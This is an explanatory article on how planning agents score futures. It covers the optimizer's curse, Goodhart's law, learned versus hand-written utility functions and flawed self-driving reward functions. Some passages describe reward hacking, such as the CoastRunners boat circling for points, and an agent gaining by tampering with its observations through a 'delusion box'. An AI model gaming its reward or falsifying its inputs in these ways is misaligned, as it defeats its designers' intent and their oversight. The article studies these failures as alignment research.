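# Learned evaluators of outcomes and hand-specified utility functions in AI agents

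## How a planning agent scores possible futures

A planning agent is a program that chooses what to do by predicting where its possible actions would lead and comparing the results. Chess programs and route finders work this way, as do many proposed designs for more general AI systems. To compare futures, the agent needs a rule that gives each one a numerical score. People can write the rule by hand as a formula, or have a program learn it from data such as the outcomes of past games or the judgments of human raters. Researchers disagree about how far learning the rule makes an agent safer, because an agent that searches hard for high scores can find the mistakes in either kind of rule.

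### A robot with three routes

Take a robot that carries a parcel across a university campus. Its planner, the part that generates possible courses of action and picks one by its score, has come up with three routes. Its world model, the part that predicts what would follow from each, supplies these forecasts:

- The main road takes 12 minutes.
- The park path takes 8 minutes if the gate is open, which happens three times in four, and 20 minutes if it is locked.
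- The underpass takes 9 minutes, but on one trip in twenty water ruins the parcel.

The robot still needs an evaluator, a function that gives a number to a state, outcome or plan so that the planner can rank its options. Suppose the makers wrote one by hand that gives 100 points for an intact parcel and subtracts 2 for every minute on the way.

Such a formula is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that encodes which outcomes the agent prefers. Two of the routes have uncertain outcomes, so the planner averages over them. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

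$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The robot multiplies the utility of each outcome $o$ that could follow by its probability, then adds up the products. The main road scores 100 − 24 = 76. The park path scores 84 with the gate open and 60 with it locked, for a probability-weighted average of 78. The underpass averages 77, so the robot takes the park path.

Now suppose the makers forgot about wet parcels and gave 100 points for any delivery. The world model still predicts the flooding correctly and the planner still finds the highest score. But the underpass now scores 82, so the robot goes that way and ruins one parcel in twenty. A better map or a longer search would not help, because the mistake is in the evaluator.

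### Utility, reward and value

A utility function scores whole outcomes. Reward is the signal for a single step or result, and the goal of training or planning is to increase its total. The robot's formula splits into rewards of −2 for each minute and +100 for handing over an intact parcel. The rewards from a trip add up to the trip's utility.

A value function estimates the total future reward an agent can expect from a state. Suppose the park gate is four minutes from the start. The robot receives −2 for the minute in which it reaches the gate, whether the gate is open or locked, but the two states have different values. If the gate is open, the robot has 4 minutes to go, so the state is worth 100 − 8 = 92. If the gate is locked, it has 16 minutes to go, so the state is worth 100 − 32 = 68. Researchers call a learned value function a critic when an agent uses it to score its own states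 or plans.

A reward model is a network trained to predict the reward that people or an environment would give. If customers would rate a delivery 4.0 and the reward model predicts 4.6, a planner that relies on the model uses 4.6.

The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties reward and value together:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

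Here $s$ is the present state, $s'$ a possible next state, $R$ the reward for the step between them, and $\gamma$ a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Under the best possible behavior, the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over chance outcomes, for the action that makes this total highest. For a short trip $\gamma$ can be 1. Before the robot can see the gate, arriving there is worth 0.75 × 92 + 0.25 × 68 = 86 points. Getting there loses 8 points, which leaves 78, the same figure as from averaging whole trips.

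### Why a search that stops early needs an evaluator

A planner could in principle follow every course of action to its end and add up the rewards. In practice the number of futures grows too fast. Three choices at each of twenty steps already give about 3.5 billion courses of action. So the planner stops after some number of steps and leaves any later rewards out of the sum.

If the robot searches only four minutes ahead, its three routes tie, because each loses 8 points and none reaches a delivery in that time. The usual fix, which Claude Shannon proposed for chess in 1950, is to add an estimate of what is still to come at the last state the search reaches. After four minutes, the true values of what remains are 84 on the main road, 86 at the gate and 85 on the way to the underpass. Subtracting the 8 points already lost gives totals of 76 for the main road, 78 for the gate and 77 for the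 underpass, so the robot correctly chooses the gate. But a small error in the estimate can change that choice. If the evaluator overrates the underpass by two points, that route scores 79 and the robot takes it.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, compared leaf-evaluation heuristics with an alternative, changing the reward function the agent plans with. They distinguished the objective reward, which is what the designer wants, from the agent's own reward, which can be different. The designer gives the agent whichever reward leads it to collect the most objective reward.

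They first proved that reward design can do everything an evaluator at the last states can do. Given any such evaluator $L$, replace the reward by

$$R_L(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - L(s) + \gamma L(s')$$

The terms for intermediate states cancel when summed over a plan, because each step adds the next state's $L$ and the following step subtracts it. This leaves the original total plus the discounted $L$ of the final state, minus the $L$ of the starting state. The starting state's $L$ is the same for every plan, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. The converse does not hold, because two plans of equal length and equal reward that end in the same state get the same score from any $L$, while a freely chosen reward can favor one path over the other.

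Sorg and colleagues then tested whether the extra freedom matters. Their agents crossed five-by-five mazes with eight pits, where one move in five went astray. One planner estimated each action's value from two sampled next states. Agents with learned rewards beat agents with learned leaf values at every search depth. Among agents given the exact optimal value function for leaf states, the one that searched one step ahead outperformed the one that searched three. Sampling made the estimates noisy, and taking the maximum of noisy estimates at each level of the tree biased the result upward. A deeper tree compounds both errors, and an evaluator applied at the leaves can do little to correct errors higher up.

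The experiment separates what the designer wants from the number the agent maximizes, but the mazes are tiny and the method is hard to apply elsewhere because the learning process must measure the objective reward directly. In the mazes, that reward was a 1 whenever the agent reached the goal. When nobody can write the objective down, there is no such signal to tune against.

### Who wrote the evaluator, and whether it can still change

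An evaluator can be either frozen or updated once the agent starts acting, whether people wrote its formula or rules directly (a hand-specified objective) or a learning process fitted its parameters to data (a learned evaluator). Discussions of AI often confuse these two properties, treating "hand-written" as if it meant "fixed" and "learned" as if it meant "adaptable".

The robot's formula is hand-written and fixed. If the company changed the points every month after reading complaints, the formula would still be hand-written, but it would no longer be fixed. The company could instead train a network on ten thousand customer ratings and install it with no further training. That network would be learned, but as fixed as the formula, and it would keep giving the same trip the same score even if customers objected. Their objections could affect its scores only if the network kept training on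 new ratings.

In the kind of system Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* considers, the AI explicitly maximizes a utility function, which may be learned from data or written by a designer. Shah sees a reason to prefer learning, since small errors in a written specification can lead to bad results and machine learning is good at narrowing down a huge space of hypotheses. He also notes that, in practice, the agent may act on the learned function before learning has converged, or may meet situations unlike the training data (out of distribution). A commenter on the essay argued that people still have to specify how to infer human goals from human behavior, that many goals fit the same behavior, and that a mistake in this specification can be exploited in the same way as a mistake in a formula. The commenter seems right that a learned evaluator moves some of the specification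 by hand into the training procedure, though how much risk moves with it probably depends on the data.

Training data for evaluators come from five main sources:

- Final results: the robot finishes a trip, and training moves the score of every state along the way toward what the trip actually earned.
- Later estimates: training moves a state's score toward the next reward plus the current estimate for the next state, which turns the Bellman equation into a learning rule.
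- Demonstrations: people steer the robot themselves, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which their choices make sense.
- Comparisons: people say which of two trips they prefer, and training raises the score of the preferred one relative to the other.
- Direct grades: a person or a checking program gives each trip a number, and the evaluator learns to predict it.

### Why the top-scored plan tends to disappoint

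Any evaluator that has to estimate will sometimes err. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it, so picking the top plan selects for both quality and overestimation. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for decision analysts. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

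*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-step proof. The top-scored plan has at least as high a score as the truly best plan, and its true worth is at most as high. The evaluator therefore overrates the top-scored plan by at least its error on the truly best plan, and that error averages zero.

The size of the effect is easiest to see when all plans are equally good. Let every plan be truly worth 0, and let the scoring errors be independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The top score is then simply the largest of $n$ random draws, and its average is

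$$E[\max] = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a draw below $x$. The integral has no simple general formula, but DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed it for large $n$, and the approximation in Gwern Branwen's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fills in 1,000.

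| Plans compared | Average overrating of the top-scored plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 500 | 3.04 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

So a planner that compares 10 worthless plans overestimates its top choice by about 1.5 points on average, and one that compares 1,000 overestimates it by about 3.2. The overestimate only roughly doubles with a hundred times as many plans because extreme errors are very rare in a normal distribution. DasGupta and colleagues also treat the Cauchy distribution, which has far heavier tails. Its median largest draw grows in proportion to $n$, from about 4.7 for 10 plans to about 459 for 1,000. How much a planner that searches more overestimates its choice therefore depends heavily on the evaluator's worst errors, which its average error may not reveal.

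An agent can overrate a plan and still choose well. Regret is how much worse the chosen behavior is than the best available, measured by the true objective, so it is zero when all plans are worth 0. The curse weakens when plans differ in true value. Smith and Winkler considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces their original figures, which were too low. At Δ = 1, the average overrating is 0.54 and the decision maker finds the best option 73% of the time. At Δ = 3, the average overrating falls to 0.07 and the success rate rises to 98%. Errors shared by all options also do less harm, because overrating every route by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

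Scoring errors do serious damage when the evaluator is much less certain about some plans than about others. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the evaluator's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The best score among the good five will be around 12, and at least one of the bad five will score higher about nine times in ten. The agent then chooses an action worth −20 instead of one worth 10, a regret of 30 points.

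Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that treats each score as a noisy measurement and pulls it toward the value expected beforehand, with a stronger pull for noisier scores. If plans' true values are typically around 0 with a standard deviation of 20, a score of 96 from the noisy group shrinks to about 4, a score of 12 from the precise group hardly moves, and the planner chooses well again. Yudkowsky objects that this assumes a correct prior and correct estimates of the noise. A search over a wide enough space of plans would also find the flaws in the prior and the noise estimates.

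Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A Bayesian acceptance rule of the kind Smith and Winkler's argument suggests did no better over whole runs than keeping every apparent improvement. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias from its reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

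A learned evaluator can mislead a planning agent even when it has good test results. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that optimization can exploit a model's prediction errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) adds that neither accuracy nor calibration rules out spurious gains, and that simple linear models may be more prone to them than complex ones. Fitting a second model on separate data generally does not show whether a gain is real. Real outcomes that were not used to make the choice are a better check.

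### Goodhart's law

The errors discussed so far have been random. The robot that ruined parcels failed because its formula left something out, which averaging could not have fixed. Both problems are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Yudkowsky's example is IBM, which once paid programmers per line of code and so made line count an even worse measure of productivity than before.

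In an AI agent, the measure in Goodhart's law is the proxy, meaning the objective the agent optimizes as opposed to the one its makers intended. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between the proxy and the intended goal. The optimizer's curse corresponds to regressional Goodhart, one of the four kinds they distinguish, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. They expect Goodhart effects to matter more as more optimization power goes into the proxy, so they consider them especially critical for AI.

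Yudkowsky uses the term "Goodhart's curse" for the tendency of a powerful agent that maximizes a proxy U to find outcomes where U exceeds the true values V, because very high values of U are disproportionately found there. Letting the agent update U as it learns helps with only part of this gap, because if its makers defined the target of that learning wrongly, better learning brings the agent closer to the wrong target.

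Some proxies still work under heavy optimization, though. If true worth and score follow a joint normal distribution and correlate positively, the plan with the highest score still has the highest expected true worth, and it will probably be very good, though less good than its score. Yudkowsky accepts this counterexample and concedes in the same article that no one had yet convincingly spelled out the exact conditions for the curse.

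## Trying to write a utility function for a paperclip maximizer

The delivery robot's makers could write its formula in one line because everything they cared about, a parcel and a number of minutes, was already a quantity in the robot's world model. Discussions of far more capable agents often assume that a bigger goal can be written the same way. The standard example, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to write the utility function such an agent would need, and concluded that people probably could not write it by hand.

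### An agent built around a fixed function

Millidge's target is the "wrapper mind", an agent whose planning machinery is wrapped around a utility function that never changes. He sets it out in pseudocode, which comes down to this loop:

```
repeat forever:
    state = update(state, sensor readings)
    plans = planner(state)
    for each plan:
        score = U(world_model(state, plan))
    carry out the plan with the highest score
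```

The planner and the utility function U are separate modules, so any planner can work with any U that accepts its forecasts. Nothing the agent experiences alters U. Millidge objects that this design assumes a "utility oracle", a function that can consistently score any state of the world, without explaining where it comes from.

For paperclips, the output of U is easy to define as the number of paperclips in the far future, everywhere the agent's actions can reach. The input is harder to define because U is code and can't take the world itself as an argument. Its input has to be either the agent's observations or the agent's internal estimate of the world.

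### Counting paperclips in sensor readings

Suppose the utility function U counts the paperclips in the camera image. The designers would have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the agent's sensors, and they probably don't. The function also ignores anything out of view. If the agent turns away from a pile of paperclips to start a wire-bending machine, its score drops, so it scores highest by staring at the pile. And if the agent later replaces its camera or adds a new kind of sensor, a function written for the old image format returns meaningless values.

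U could take the whole history of observations and keep counting the paperclips that the camera recorded last week. But some of those may have melted since, and working out which ones requires a model of the world, so the designers would in effect be writing a function of the model.

An agent scored on its observations also has a reason to tamper with them. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses Ring and Orseau's thought experiment about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with ones it chooses. Suppose the box delivers the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while honest work averages 0.8. If the agent gives probability $P$ to the existence of such a box, seeking it is worth at least $P$ and honest work is worth at most $0.8P + (1-P)$. Seeking the box is the better choice once $P$ exceeds about 0.83, and exploration can push $P$ close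 to 1 if the box exists. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments fall short of complete proofs.

Millidge's standard example of a wrapper mind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent, which no computer could run. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, favoring simple ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A commenter objected that AIXI has no utility function. It has an input channel for rewards, and its hypotheses predict the reward along with its other inputs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the standard agent the same way, so AIXI belongs with the agents that score observations and has the same problem with delusion boxes.

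Wyeth and Hutter then extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over histories of actions and percepts, and prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous one. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite history, so the designer of the extended agent must also decide whether the end of that history counts as the agent's death and how much utility to assign it. The commenter was right about AIXI, but the main argument still holds because people have to supply the extended agent's utility function, U.

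### Counting paperclips in the world model

If U reads the agent's internal estimate of the world instead, paperclips in a closed warehouse count. A new camera does no harm either, provided the agent learns how the new readings bear on the same estimate. Hibbard proposed this as a cure for self-delusion. His own motives work that way, he observes: his dogs are out of sight, he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and what he cares about is how they are, whether or not he can see them. His agent first infers the most probable model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$, then computes utility from the model's possible internal states $z$:

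$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

If the model gives a 90% probability that a warehouse still holds 1,000 paperclips and a 10% probability that it has burned down, the warehouse counts as 900 paperclips. The agent learns this model from its actions as well as its observations, and it gains nothing by tampering with the camera as long as the model reflects the tampering. Hibbard shows this in two small examples but does not prove it for agents in general.

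Writing $u_q$ is difficult because designers have to do it before $q$ exists. In chess, they know the environment completely and can build the model in. For the physical world, Hibbard proposes that they supply specifications, such as descriptions, images and tables of numbers, which the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. But matching pictures of paperclips to a neural network's internal states is itself a machine learning task, so this "hand-written" function contains a learned evaluator. Millidge makes much the same point about any learned mapping from human concepts to an agent's internal states.

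A good match may also not last, because a learning agent may replace its ontology, the set of concepts its model uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its utility function refers to things that the new model may not contain.

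De Blanc's remedy is to find a map $\phi$ from states of the new model to probabilities over states of the old one, and to score each new state by its expected old utility under those probabilities. An algorithm chooses $\phi$, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other's behavior and sensor readings as closely as possible. He tried it on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent first models the corridor as having four locations, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the new ends mapped to the old ends, and the new middle location mapped about evenly to the old second and third. The agent still got full utility at the right end and none elsewhere.

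This example is easy because the sensors identify the goal location directly. If the goal had been the second location from the left, the same map would have given full credit there and half credit in the middle, and it is unclear whether the designer would have agreed. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and becomes intractable for large models.

One objection is that the problem never arises, because an agent whose beliefs and utility function share one set of concepts never abandons those concepts. It either grows more and more confused or reconstructs the new physics in the old terms, and its utility function still applies in both cases. The objection seems right for an agent whose designers chose its concepts, but it doesn't help with a neural network that forms its own.

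A more hopeful reply comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, who asked when one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, and that each agent's concepts account for everything the two parts have in common. Translation is then guaranteed exactly when the first agent's concept meets two conditions:

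- Mediation: given the concept's value, the two parts are statistically independent.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine the concept's value.

The guarantee holds because the second agent's concepts must capture whatever the two parts share, and redundancy makes the first agent's concept part of what they share. Conversely, a guarantee that holds whatever concept the second agent uses requires redundancy, because that agent might use one of the observable parts itself as its concept.

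Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is temperature. Separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium all have the same temperature and are otherwise independent, so the goal of de Blanc's thermostat may survive a change of ontology more easily than he thought. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls this work "a first answer" to whether minds that make the same predictions must have translatable concepts. But an agent usually changes its ontology because the new one predicts better, so the assumption of equal predictions may not hold. Some distributions also have no concept that plays the role temperature plays in the gas, and nobody has shown that "paperclip" is such a concept.

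Even if an agent's concepts eventually settle, a designer who wants to hard-code U at the start has to know how a future superintelligence will represent paperclips. Millidge thinks this is probably impossible to get right in every detail, though he admits he can't prove it.

### Coherence arguments

One possible answer is that capable agents will end up with consistent utility functions whether or not anyone writes them. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. A trader can swap the agent's C for B, then B for A, then A for C, leaving the agent where it began but three dollars poorer. The general conclusion of coherence arguments is that an agent nobody can exploit must choose as if it maximized some utility function.

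Millidge replies that the arguments leave out the computation required. A world with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible states and one with 40 has about a trillion, so no real agent can work out its preferences over all of them. A trader also needs computation to find a profitable cycle, and the agent can stop dealing with anyone it keeps losing to.

His point about the resources required is more convincing for some utility functions than for others. Any program that computes one number per state ranks states without cycles, and a program that counts bright pixels does so with very few resources. A consistent function that also tracks what its designers meant requires far more. Coherence arguments don't help build such a function, since they don't establish which utility function an agent will have or how the agent came to have it.

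### The case for learning the function

Millidge concludes that advanced agents will need a learned utility function, trained on examples of states and their utilities that people or the environment provide.

Millidge lists several drawbacks of a learned function. It may generalize wrongly from a limited set of examples, and if it keeps learning, it may drift as new experiences come in. It is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Millidge expects that a planner will often find it easier to push the function into unfamiliar states, where its errors are large, than to solve the problem.

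Millidge sets two main benefits against these drawbacks. People could correct the function after deployment by giving it new data. And because it would probably use the same kind of neural network and training as the rest of the agent, what it learns about human values should generalize about as far as the agent's abilities do. This second claim matters a great deal because a standard worry is that an agent's abilities will carry over to new situations but its values won't. Millidge supports the claim mostly by pointing to the similar architectures, and he concedes that utilities could generalize worse, for instance if there are too few examples of them. The first benefit also brings one of the drawbacks, since new data could corrupt the function as well as correct it.

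Millidge also expects a natural limit on the damage. He thinks a planner that exploits errors in its utility function would act incoherently, because its plans would fit noise instead of any goal, so the agent could optimize only as well as its utility function generalizes. One critic answered that choosing the best action by any utility function is coherent by definition. For example, if the function had broken down into a score for certain sensor readings, the agent would stably pursue those readings, much as AIXI pursues reward.

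The critic has the stronger argument when the function is fixed. The robot that ruined one parcel in twenty did so consistently. An agent might look erratic if a different error determined its choice in each new situation, but a competent planner would still be making every choice, and the erratic behavior could still be harmful.

### When a learned function stops learning

Both of the benefits Millidge hopes for are weaker if developers train the function once and then freeze it. In *The Specification Trap*, a philosophical paper first released in 2025, Spizzirri (2026) argues that a specification of values becomes dangerous at closure, the moment it stops updating from the process it governs. His argument therefore covers frozen reward models as well as hand-written formulas. He argues that retraining a reward model every few months doesn't solve the problem, because the system optimizes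 a fixed target between updates.

Spizzirri's case rests on three ideas: data about what people choose does not establish what they ought to choose, some human values have no common scale on which to trade them off, and a capable system changes the world in ways that shift the meaning of the concepts in its specification. He illustrates the third with an assistant trained to get users' consent, which at the time of training means explicit approval. If the assistant later builds such rapport with users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused, "consent" covers two different things that the training data did not distinguish. Unlike in de Blanc's problem, where the agent's concepts change, the agent's concept here stays the same while the world it applies to changes.

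Spizzirri accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools under outside supervision, and he doesn't claim to prove that every closed approach must fail. His alternative is an agent whose values develop through continuing interaction and whose framework for understanding values can also change. He leaves open whether anyone can build one. Such an agent would also be the most exposed to the drift that Millidge lists as a drawback.

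### One wrongly scored state

Two mathematical papers from 2026 address how accurate an objective has to be before it is safe to optimize hard. Their analyses apply whether people wrote the objective or a network learned it.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) compare a human value function $f$ with an agent's value function $g$. An optimizer of power $k$ shifts probability toward states with high $g$, and as $k$ grows without limit, all the probability ends up on states where $g$ is at or near its highest value. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the starting probability of each state $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$ and rescales. They call $g$ catastrophic if unlimited optimization drives expected human value to its minimum, whatever the optimizer and the starting probabilities.

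The simplest setting has finitely many states with values between 0 and 1, and a training process that guarantees that $g$ differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\beta$ of them. If people rate every state below 1, a catastrophic $g$ can meet this guarantee whenever $\beta$ allows at least one wrong state, which means $\beta \ge 1/|X|$ for $|X|$ states. The proof constructs a $g$ that equals $f$ everywhere except at the worst state, where $g$ equals 1.

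Their example is an agent that controls two railway switches:

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With all four settings equally likely at the start, the average human value is 0.5. A Boltzmann optimizer lowers it to about 0.26 at $k = 10$ and 0.006 at $k = 50$. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a test would have to rule out even a single error among them.

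The requirement is looser if many different states would satisfy people. If $f$ takes at least three values, a catastrophic $g$ must assign the wrong value to every perfect state and at least one other. If 100,000 of a million states are perfect, a $g$ with a 10% error rate could not cause total catastrophe, though it could cause lesser losses.

But Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, for every continuous $f$ and every nonzero tolerance, some catastrophic $g$ passes the test, because $g$ can have a spike at the worst state that is too thin for the test to detect. Another of their theorems covers an agent that values everything people value but makes different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

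These proofs show that bad objectives exist but don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe their spike as unnatural and expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They still suggest limiting optimization, for instance with quantilizers, which pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of actions instead of taking the best one.

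### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, under its assumptions, virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. In the paper's model, the agent knows its environment and maximizes a proxy reward $\hat r$, while the designer's true reward is $r^*$.

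They define catastrophe by comparison with two ignorant agents. A robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The best expected true reward from such an uninformed policy is $V_0$. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward function rearranges the world to suit it, with an expected true reward $\bar V$ that they take to be near zero and far below $V_0$. Performance below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two counts as catastrophic. To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

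$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{KL}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The second factor measures how far a coin with heads probability $V^\dagger$ departs from one with heads probability $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best arbitrary reward function. This factor grows with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. In the first factor, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent aiming for outcome $o$ could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to attain, so the proxy has to mark enough good ones that at least one is attainable.

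The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With a threshold of 0.5 and 0.001 for $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, the second factor is about 4 bits. If no outcome can be reached with probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. That fits in half a gigabyte, but a person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so supplying that information would take at least 4 billion choices. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for a coding agent whose outcomes are long records of prompts, data and logs, with terabytes for a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

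The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, and no learned evaluator could generalize. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups, and gives a bound of the same form. Marklund and colleagues argue that this bound would often be as large as the first, but their argument assumes a deterministic environment in which all outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. Millidge counts on generalization across dissimilar outcomes, which neither theorem rules out.

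A third theorem gives some reason for optimism about limited agents. No matter how few bits the designer can convey, the agent does better than $V_0$ with some proxy and some level of optimization, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in the true environment. Developers already limit optimization when they keep a language model close to its original version during training, or stop training early. All three theorems concern an objective fixed before the agent learns about its environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when continually updating the objective could avert catastrophe.

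## Hand-written reward functions for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a practical test of whether experts can write an objective by hand. Many researchers train driving programs by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience to maximize reward. They have to write a reward function that combines safety, progress, traffic law and comfort into a single number. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 publications, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in detail, usually by writing to the researchers.

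### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four in the table means the function has a flaw, and failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

| Check | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The function rewards a style of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best behavior stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, 2 more arguably; none of the 8 shaped functions studied in detail had a guarantee |
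| Preference order | A clearly worse trip scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | The function accepts far more crashes than people do | 9 of 9 failed |
| Loopholes | The agent learns bad behavior that the function encourages | 1 mild case |
| Missing attributes | The function leaves out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | The function counts one outcome twice | No count |
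| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the function until the agent did well | 8 of 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits details such as the discount factor or when a trip ends | 9 of 10 failed |

Shaping means adding rewards for behavior that usually goes with good driving, so that the agent gets feedback long before it reaches its destination. The reward function in one of the 19 publications penalized every lane change, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. One safe form of shaping adds the terms that Sorg and colleagues used to reproduce a leaf evaluator $L$. These terms don't change the best behavior if $L$ is zero at the end of every trip.

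The classic example of an agent exploiting a loophole in its reward function comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained on the game. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players. Researchers call this reward hacking, though Knox and colleagues consider the term unfair to the agent, which correctly optimized a flawed function. They found nothing so dramatic in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already tuned such behavior away. The closest case was a racing car that kept to the middle of the track instead of taking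 faster lines, because its reward function favored the middle.

### A crash, a parked car and a successful trip

Knox and colleagues compared three trips to check preference order and risk tolerance: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, one in which it stays parked, and one in which it arrives safely. Almost anyone would rank the safe arrival highest and the crash lowest.

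Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash a higher total than the parked car. One of them, which came with the widely used driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per meter of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a one-kilometer route, the crash earns 501 points, the parked car 0 and the safe arrival 1,003.

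The other two functions rank the trips correctly, so the remaining question is how much risk they accept. For some probability $p$ of arriving safely, driving and staying parked have the same expected total $G$:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

One of the two functions is for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 points every fifth of a second, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and earns 0.8. A crash halfway earns −10.1. A car that never moves loses 1 point before the 20-second time limit. The solution is

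$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} \approx 0.835$$

So this function favors driving as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one crossing in six. At that rate, the car completes $p/(1-p) \approx 5.1$ crossings per crash, plus half of the crossing in which it crashes. Each crossing is about 20 meters long, so the car drives 0.11 km per crash.

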